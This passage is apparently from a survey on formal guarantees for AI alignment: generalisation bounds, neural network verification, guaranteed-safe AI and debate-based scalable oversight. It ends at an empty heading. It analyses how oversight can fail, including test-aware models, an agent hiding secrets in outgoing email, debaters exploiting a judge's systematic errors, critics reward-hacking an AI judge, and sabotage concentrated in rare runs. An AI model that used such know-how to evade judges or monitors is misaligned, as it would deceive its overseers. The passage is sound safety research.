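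The guarantee covers the student, which was created to obtain the bound, and not the teacher, which was trained in the ordinary way. Other recent bounds are weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) certifies a loss of at most 14.8 bits for GPT-2 Small, where random guessing gives 15.6. With a smaller calibration set, the bound rises to 20.1 bits and becomes vacuous.

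For alignment, how little a bound covers matters more than its numerical value. A token-level bound holds the preceding text fixed, so it does not cover new documents, let alone new users. Finzi and colleagues add that what a model writes may matter more than its loss on natural text. No bound of this kind limits how often a model lies or helps with an attack. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian account in which simple solutions are the degenerate ones, offers a different explanation of why networks generalise, but it also assumes a fixed source of data.

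### Alignment as generalisation

A PAC guarantee, however tight, applies only to the loss and distribution that the developer chose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept this and study generalisation to new requirements as well as to new examples. In their Aligned-PAC framework, each requirement is a proxy with its own loss, distribution and threshold. The developer draws the training requirements independently from a population T, then draws examples from each requirement's distribution.

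*Beyond the Black Box* describes a related result by Zakerinia and colleagues, in which the generalisation gap for a group of learning tasks depends on how short a joint description of all the solutions can be. Tasks with more in common need less data each. This gives some reason to hope that requirements that share an intention might also generalise, but this is unproved, and Aligned-PAC requires a single system that meets all of them.

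To measure success, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which the system's average loss on a requirement exceeds the threshold, count it as zero if the requirement is met, and square it. The risk of a system is the average of these squares. They define the mis-alignment gap as

G(h) = (risk over T) − (risk over the training requirements).

A large positive gap means that the system's results on the training requirements overstate how well it meets requirements in general. A small gap by itself does not show that the system behaves well, because a system that violates every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

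Their validation theorem estimates G for a finished system. The procedure draws N fresh requirements from T and k examples for each, averages the squared violations, does the same for N random picks from the training requirements, and subtracts the second average from the first. N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε suffice, both rounded up. At accuracy 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that means 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 fresh examples. Averaging over 3,506 requirements can put the estimate of each risk off by 0.025, and estimating each requirement's loss from only ten examples can add another 0.025. The total error is therefore at most 0.05 for each risk and at most 0.1 for the difference. The second error is a bias that more requirements won't remove. For example, if a system's losses are coin flips averaging exactly the threshold of 1/2, its true violation is zero, but the average of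 ten flips will often be above 1/2, and the squared violations then average 0.0125.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network, for the same reason that a held-out test needed only 740 examples. An accuracy of 0.1 is weaker than it sounds because the risk is measured on a squared scale. A system that exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on every requirement has a risk of 0.09, which an estimate accurate to within 0.1 cannot reliably distinguish from zero. To detect an excess of 0.1 on every requirement, the developer needs an accuracy of about 0.01, for which the simple method requires 70 million examples.

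A second theorem needs fewer examples and is closer to what a safety engineer would want. The developer tests the system on a number of fresh requirements and accepts it only if it passes all of them. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, 2,100 in all, a system that violates more than 10 per cent of requirements by a margin above 0.1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. But a collision rate 0.1 above the acceptable one would be a catastrophe, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.001 takes about 21 million.

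Both theorems assess a system that already exists. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call it the principal question how many requirements a developer needs during training for the system to generalise to the others, and they leave it open. For a finite class they point to the union bound. Under that bound, the million-parameter network would need 1.1 billion training requirements for a 5-point guarantee, even if the developer could measure the loss on each requirement exactly.

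### Combining models to meet every requirement

Training on the average loss over all requirements brings back the old trouble, in which gains on easy requirements hide failures on hard ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a method they call proxy-boosting:

1. Give every training requirement the same weight and train a model on the weighted average loss.
2. Test the model on fresh examples from each requirement, and raise the weight of a requirement exponentially with the amount by which the model missed its threshold.
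3. Train another model with the new weights, and repeat for B rounds.
4. For each use, pick one of the B models at random.

If the models keep failing a requirement, its weight increases until training has to address it. The theorem guarantees that the random mixture meets every training requirement, with some slack, under two assumptions. The first is that some single system satisfies practically every requirement in T by a margin γ. The second is that, for any weighting, training produces a model whose true weighted loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is smaller than γ.

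The first assumption fails whenever requirements conflict, as they will if one group wants a system to answer a question and another wants it to refuse. The second presupposes that gradient descent finds a good solution and that the solution generalises from the training examples, which deep learning theory has not proved. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that this is an assumption about the learning procedure and that they have not estimated what it would take to satisfy it.

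The number of rounds that the theorem shows to be sufficient is also high. With 100 requirements, 95 per cent confidence, γ − ξ = 0.1 and one example per requirement in each test, it is about 24,000 rounds, each of which produces a model. Very large tests reduce this to about 1,600. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of models, not to each model separately. If one of 20 driving models hits every hazard and the others hit none, a mixture that picks a model at random for each trip has a collision rate of 5 per cent. This meets a threshold of 10 per cent, but on one trip in 20 the car hits every hazard.

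### What the requirements leave out

All of this depends on T, the weighted collection of requirements, which somebody has to build. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that "the framework does not solve alignment in full". They warn that a large collection may consist mostly of near-duplicates, and that each requirement counts only in proportion to its weight. For example, a requirement to refuse help with a bioweapon could make up a thousandth of T. A system that fails this requirement but meets all the others would pass the 60-requirement test about 94 per cent of the time. The developer can raise the requirement's weight, but only after thinking of the requirement.

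Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, which would make it possible to produce a large number of them. However, that system may have the same blind spots as the system under test. The most useful generator would study a model's failures and look for more like them, as a human tester would. Its requirements would then no longer be independent draws from a fixed population, so the theorems would not apply to them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that such generators need a different analysis.

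Some models already behave differently when they detect a test, which poses another problem. This behaviour breaks none of the framework's assumptions, because the framework treats a system as a fixed function of its input, and a fixed function can be careful on recognisable test inputs and careless on others. If the examples for each requirement come from a simulator, the certificate of low loss is valid in the simulator but does not cover real use. Drawing the examples from real use would close this gap, but a developer can do that only for requirements whose violations are tolerable there.

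## Proving properties of a particular network

Generalisation bounds concern averages over a source of examples, so a network with a good bound can still fail badly on particular inputs. Formal verification tries to prove that one network, with its weights fixed, has some property for every input in a stated set. It needs no assumption about how likely each input is or how training produced the weights.

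A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output should meet for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs from a particular photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness step in each colour value, and the condition might be that the classifier still labels the picture a stop sign. A verifier searches for either a proof that the condition holds throughout the set or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates it. Trying every input is infeasible because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with three options for each value the set contains about 10^1466 pictures.

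### Bounding a small network

Many networks use the nonlinear function max(0, z), known as ReLU. Suppose each layer of a network receives one number x, computes two ReLU neurons and combines them:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.

One of the two neurons is always zero, so the output equals 2|x| − 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does the output, which is the next layer's input. The final output therefore never exceeds 1, however many layers the network has. Suppose the specification is that it must never exceed 2.

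The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a range for each number from the ranges of the numbers that feed into it. Here h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, which puts the first layer's output between −1 and 3. This range gives neither a proof nor a counterexample. It is too wide because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although they cannot both be 1, since x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Each later layer starts from a range that is already too wide, so the upper bound grows from 3 after one layer to 7 after two, 15 after three and 2,047 after ten, while the true maximum is always 1.

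Better methods keep track of how the numbers depend on one another. A zonotope describes a whole layer by writing every number in it as a sum of shared unknown terms, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends it as a good trade-off between efficiency and expressive power. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the linear part of a layer then needs no approximation, and a straight line plus an error interval encloses each nonlinear part. In the example, h₁ is always within 1/4 of x/2 + 1/4, and h₂ is within 1/4 of −x/2 + 1/4. When the verifier adds them, the x terms cancel, so the sum lies between 0 and 1 and the output between −1 and 1. The bound is now exact at every depth. The example is unusual, because in most networks the error intervals still accumulate, though more slowly.

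A verifier can also split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is zero, and interval bounds alone put the output between −1 and 1. The same bounds hold if x is at most 0. Enough splitting always gives an exact answer, but N neurons of undecided sign produce up to 2^N cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

### The hardness result and the current scale

No known method avoids this growth on every network. In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is satisfied.

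A network can encode any such puzzle. Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, the neuron max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is zero exactly when a + (1 − b) + c is at least 1. For each variable, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that could always quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, would quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

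NP-completeness is a worst-case claim, and typical instances may be much easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four tools solved all 100 random puzzles in this form, which had up to 100 variables.

In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bounds with case splitting. One set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

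The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The same network was also the largest in the previous year's contest, described in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger.

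Even that comparison makes the field look stronger than it is, because language models are transformers, which are harder to bound. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses networks of about 70,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of its 200 specifications. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and the organisers reject a claimed proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They rejected ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks.

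*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on the attention scores in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. These scores determine how much each token draws on the others. The bounds do not cover the text the model generates.

Networks that are easy to verify are also less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. One of them gets 57 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images right, and is provably right on 35 per cent when each colour value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The ordinary Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained got up to 89 per cent right. The proofs also have a small gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the networks run with rounding.

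In the safeNLP benchmark, the property to be proved is about language. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated rephrasings and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around those lists, and the specification requires a classifier with about 4,000 parameters to label every point in the box as such a question. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662.

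The box only approximates the set of sentences that mean the same as this question. Some points in it may correspond to no sentence, and a rephrasing nobody thought of may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

### World model, specification, verifier

Proving a condition on a network's outputs does not by itself show that the system is safe. Whether it is safe to open a valve, for example, depends on what the valve is connected to. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the system's environment in the proof. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the environment behaves, the safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier establishes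 that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an outright proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

Suppose a network controls the drain of a 100-litre tank. In the world model, between 0 and 3 litres flow in each second, and the open drain removes 5 litres each second. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. A verifier only has to prove that the network opens the drain at every level above 97 litres. From 97 litres or less, the level can reach at most 100 in the next second, and from any higher level it can reach at most 98. Checking the network over that one range of inputs is therefore enough to prove that the tank never overflows, however long the system runs. VNN-COMP includes a set of 12 problems of this kind, about controllers with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all of them.

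### ARIA's programme

The best-funded attempt to put the proposal into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple led it at first. In its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

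The programme has since dropped much of that plan. ARIA cancelled a large award for a dedicated machine learning team shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, it explained that its director thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis Nora Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity the first field of application.

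So far, the programme has mostly produced a set of funded teams and a design. Ammann describes an open-source toolkit in which many AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs, and a small trusted program checks them. Six teams work on how such specifications should reflect the values of the people they affect. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from Android code to the containment of AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027 and defines success as a few credible demonstrations by then.

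Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as the precedent. Its formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The revised programme applies the same approach to software that AI writes. It could make computers much harder to attack, including for a misaligned AI, but its proofs would cover what an AI system produces, not what the system is trying to do.

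### Objections and replies

Critics of the wider proposal say that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Biology is the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that we do not know what all of human DNA does, and estimates that modelling biology to the required standard would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model need not be complete, because it can overestimate what might happen. The tank model does this when it allows any inflow up to 3 litres, whatever its source. This works when harm has to pass through a narrow channel such as a valve. It fails for a system that designs new proteins, because a model cautious enough to cover what we don't know would have to treat nearly every new protein as possibly dangerous, and the only system that could pass would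 be one that designs nothing. The cautious world model has the same weakness as interval bounds, which are sound but can become too loose to prove anything useful.

A related objection is that harm cannot be specified. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Somebody still has to define a harmful outcome, and the baseline is not obvious either. If an AI system has ordered a hospital's drugs for a year, "doing nothing" could mean that the former staff order them or that nobody does.

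Supporters can answer that people can at least read a specification. Ammann expects verification to concentrate trust in the specifications and their assumptions, and wants tools that help people find gaps in them. Checking a short specification is easier than auditing a trillion weights, but a general definition of harm would not be short. Levine gives an example of a tool that returned a correct proof of the wrong inequality, which shows that a gap can survive even in mathematics, where specifications are cleanest.

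A property proved about a model may also fail in the real world. If a burst main sends 10 litres a second into the tank, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. Ammann proposes a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the model, combined with a backup controller. This helps against failures that are visible and slow, but much less against an adversary that looks for whatever the model left out, as a capable misaligned system would.

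Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that building only verified tools would be uncompetitive with building generally capable AI. He welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans the sale of drugs without them. He also hopes to extract the algorithms that networks have learned as ordinary code and prove that code correct. A ban would deal with the competitive problem, but developers would still need a way to obtain the bounds.

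### What can be specified

These objections are much weaker against some specifications than others. Consider an AI agent that can act on a computer only by sending requests to a control program. The rule "never write to a file outside this folder" is a precise condition on each request. A proof that the control program enforces this rule can cover every possible request, so nobody has to analyse the agent's network. The proof therefore holds for a network of any size, including one that is trying to break the rule. It assumes that the operating system and the hardware work as described, and that the control program is the agent's only way to act.

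A rule against irreversible actions without confirmation is similar but takes more work. It could require every deletion, payment or outgoing message to follow a confirmation that names the same action and arrives through a channel the agent cannot write to. Somebody has to list the irreversible actions and will probably miss some. A proof that the agent follows the rule also does not show that the user understood what they confirmed, and a person who confirms a hundred requests a day will stop reading them.

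Guarding against harmful combinations of permitted actions is harder. An agent that may read private files and send confirmed messages could hide a password in a harmless-looking email. A stricter rule could forbid private files from influencing outgoing messages, and there are established techniques for proving that a system follows such a rule. But the agent could then no longer answer an email about the contents of a private file.

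Honesty is hard to specify for a different reason. Two systems may give the same false answer to the same question, one because it is mistaken and the other because it is lying, so no condition on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The specification would have to define a network's beliefs in terms of its weights and activations. Nobody has a definition precise enough for a proof, and inspecting a network's internals is itself a hard problem.

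Whether an agent respects a user's intent depends on facts that may not appear in the input. If two people ask an agent to tidy identical folders, one may want the old drafts deleted while the other is keeping them for a court case. A rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything would protect the second person, but it would also mean many needless questions for the first. Yet either person could say afterwards whether the agent had done what they meant, and people can often recognise a misleading answer once someone shows them how it misled, even if they could not have written the rule in advance.

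## Complexity theory and the supervision of stronger systems

Scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge supervises a more capable system, relies on people's ability to recognise a flaw once it is pointed out. Its mathematics comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier need not be able to solve the problem itself, as long as the rules lead it to reject false claims.

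### A dispute about 1,024 numbers

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, both know a list of 1,024 whole numbers that add up to 50,000. Alice tells a human judge that the total is 50,006. The judge has time to look up only one number, so the rules require Alice to split her claim. She states the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to 50,006. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it the same way, and they continue. After ten rounds the disputed part is a single number. Alice has said it is 37, the judge looks it up and finds 31, and Bob wins.

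If Alice had given the right total, she could have told the truth at every split. Whichever halves Bob chose, the last number would have been one she had stated correctly, so her best strategy is to be honest from the start. The judge does ten additions and one look-up, and a list of a million numbers would take only twenty rounds.

Bob finds the error every time because he can do the sums. If the judge instead chose halves by tossing a coin, and only one of Alice's numbers was wrong, the judge would find it one time in 1,024.

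### What perfect debaters could settle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a game in which two agents argue about a question, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Their theorem concerns which problems such a judge could settle. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual stand-in for "practical", if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if finding the proof is hard. A completed sudoku is such a proof. A judge who directly checks one system's answer and justification can settle problems in NP. The class PSPACE contains every problem that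 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A written proof would need a reply to every possible move, so it would be too long for any judge to read. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, after which a novice can count the score.

The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE question can be written as a question about such a game, namely whether the first player has a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on, until a simple check shows that they have won. Almost all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody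 has proved it.

Irving and colleagues presented this only as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained networks do not play optimally. They also ran a small test on MNIST, in which they trained a judge to recognise a handwritten digit from six randomly chosen pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible lies. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent. The debaters found their moves by searching with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate.

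### When the honest side has limited computing power

A theorem that gives debaters unlimited computing power can hide cases where a lie is quick to tell but slow to refute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit. They model human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can query but not analyse. Adi Shamir had proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. His theorem fails once the problem involves a black box, but competition between two provers avoids this limitation.

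In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. People's judgements vary, so in another version Alice predicts them. Suppose she is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out as flawed, predicting that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her prediction.

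This version assumes that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kε. The number of human judgements needed then grows like K² and does not depend on the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgement when K = 1. Tighter analysis would lower this number.

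Another limit is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could have checked in full. The game with 1,024 numbers avoids this because Alice fills in only the branch that Bob disputes, but it works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a strategy, seen in earlier experiments, that lets Alice exploit this. Alice claims that a number with 2,048 binary digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. To support the claim, she divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false. To say which, he would have to factor the number, and much of the world's encryption depends on that being infeasible. If he instead guesses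 which half contains the factor in each of about 1,000 rounds, his chance of finding it is negligible, because the smaller factor has up to 2^1024 candidates.

The judge can't let Bob win just for claiming that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long and correct argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge. Suppose a dishonest Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and cannot tell which it is. Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one she picks is probably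 true, so he is off by only 0.1, and if he does the same in the next round, by only 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing. An honest Alice who knows all the answers can keep picking the subclaim where Bob's error is largest until he contradicts himself or the human judgement shows he is wrong. The rewards grow each round, so this final win outweighs her earlier losses.

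Honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose Alice concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 100. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could be slightly wrong about every subclaim and very wrong about the conclusion, while being penalized only a little for each error.

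If an argument is unstable, Bob can win against it even when it is true. The protocol is therefore safe without stability, but it will reject many correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical steps separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

Their theorem gives Bob computation "comparable" to Alice's, but the bound on Bob's computation grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. Nine subclaims contribute a factor of about 134 million, and 99 subclaims a factor of about 10^89. The guarantee also holds only on average over a stated distribution of questions. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a good reply, so Bob may need a different strategy if Alice changes hers.

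### The 2026 protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two weaknesses for the same class of problems. Alice gives her subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once, or picks a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even without knowing which are false, Bob has a better than one in four chance of hitting a false claim if he picks one of the 66 at random. For other kinds of argument, a linear program gives the probabilities with which he should pick, and his chance is at least 1/ρ. Over d levels of debate it is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of exposing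 the lie, while the full tree contains 970,299 elementary claims.

This also deals with the false prime. Splitting the possible factors into two ranges has a ρ of only 2, but Alice would need about 1,000 levels to get down to single candidates. Bob's guaranteed chance of catching her shrinks with every level, so the protocol has to fix a small number of levels in advance. To finish in ten levels, she would have to split each range into more than 2^100 parts. A factor in any one part makes her claim false, so ρ would be just as large, and she would lose because her argument is too sensitive. If the number is prime, an honest Alice can use a short and stable argument based on the Miller–Rabin test, which checks a number against randomly chosen bases. A prime passes with every base, whereas a composite fails with at least three quarters of them. Alice can claim that the number passes with most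 of 100 random bases. Because a prime passes with all of them, this claim has ρ = 2, and it takes only one level of debate.

Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries. Handling more delicate arguments would therefore require some assumption about the structure of human judgement.

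Other recent work removes Bob. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single prover with modest computing power convinces the judge, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on returning the prover to an earlier state before each question. Its experiment used majority votes over partial views of 50 images, which were selected because their votes were robust. The judge could have estimated those votes without the prover by sampling about as many views as the experiment used.

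### The premises of a safety case

A theorem about the game does not establish that a system trained on it is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses an agent for research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then staff reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent will sabotage the research. The argument, slightly rearranged here, has seven premises.

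| Premise | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Debaters of realistic size can play the game almost optimally | Theorem | Proofs exist, given stable arguments and debaters who know the answers |
| 2. Further training no longer improves either debater | Measurement | Developers can watch the returns from training diminish |
| 3. The debaters have reached near-optimal play, not a poorer resting point | Empirical bet | No known method can establish this |
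| 4. Near-optimal play gives almost the same answers as examining every branch of the argument | Theorem | Proofs exist, given stable arguments |
| 5. Examining every branch, with small errors, would give mostly true answers | Empirical bet | Depends on the human judges and on the kind of question |
| 6. The error rate stays low when the system is in use | Part theorem, part engineering | Requires continued training on debates about the system's actual work |
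| 7. At that error rate, the system cannot do unacceptable harm | Empirical bet | Rests on experts' analysis of what it could do from the datacentre |

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong case along these lines. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before that protocol was published, and the main theorem in an early preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, who then joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

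*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases depart from practice in industries that have used them for longer. In those industries, a safety case guides the control of hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system.

### Experiments with language models

The early experiments tested whether watching a debate helps a weaker judge, but they did not train the debaters to win. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got positive results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues got more mixed results when the debaters had no such information. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in both studies were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half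 the time. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

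In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With debate, the judge kept this ability for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training. Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent reached by training directly on the correct answers.

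These gains depended on a word limit that has no counterpart in the theorems. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also restricts honest critics. They think that without such limits, debate training will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. In concurrent work on easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

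The judge in these experiments was also an AI model. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that the choice of judge matters. If so, experiments with AI judges may understate how much debate can help people, but they may accurately reflect how debate would work in training, where developers can't have a person judge every debate.

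None of this work tests the theorems closely. Kenton and colleagues used one critique and at most one rebuttal, without dividing claims into subclaims or checking for stability. Their results support the general idea that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool.

### Errors the judge always makes

Random mistakes by the judge average out over many debates, but a mistake the judge makes every time does not. If the judge in the first example always misreads one particular 31 as 37, Alice can overstate the total by 6 and put the whole error in that number. Bob correctly traces the error to that number, but the judge sides with Alice. A more capable Alice is better at finding such weaknesses.

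Even with stable arguments, a false conclusion guarantees Bob only a one in 64 chance of reaching a false elementary claim when ρ = 4 and there are three levels. If the judge reliably accepts a few particular false claims, and Alice can make all her false claims of that kind, Bob will never win.

Most of the theorems define the correct answer as the one that follows from human judgements, so they do not cover errors in those judgements. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when some judgements are wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe, and suggested training judges or taking a majority vote among them. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to AI research and exclude questions of value, where they expect human errors to be more systematic. They also point out that a debater could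 use a term in different senses in different subclaims, each of which would look correct to a judge who sees only that subclaim.

### Truthful answers and safe agents

An agent that is honest in Buhl and colleagues' sense, meaning that it gives correct answers, may still be unsafe. A research paper could contain only true statements and still mislead through its emphasis, or steer a company towards worse projects over many months. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters who are honest and keep to the rules can still disclose information through the transcript that they should not.

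A low error rate is also weaker protection than it seems. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors were independent, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent could have the same error rate if it did nothing wrong in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the next. Continued training during use is meant to prevent this, but it would have to correct the agent before the tenth bad action. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails where a single action could cause a disaster.

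### Whether training gets there

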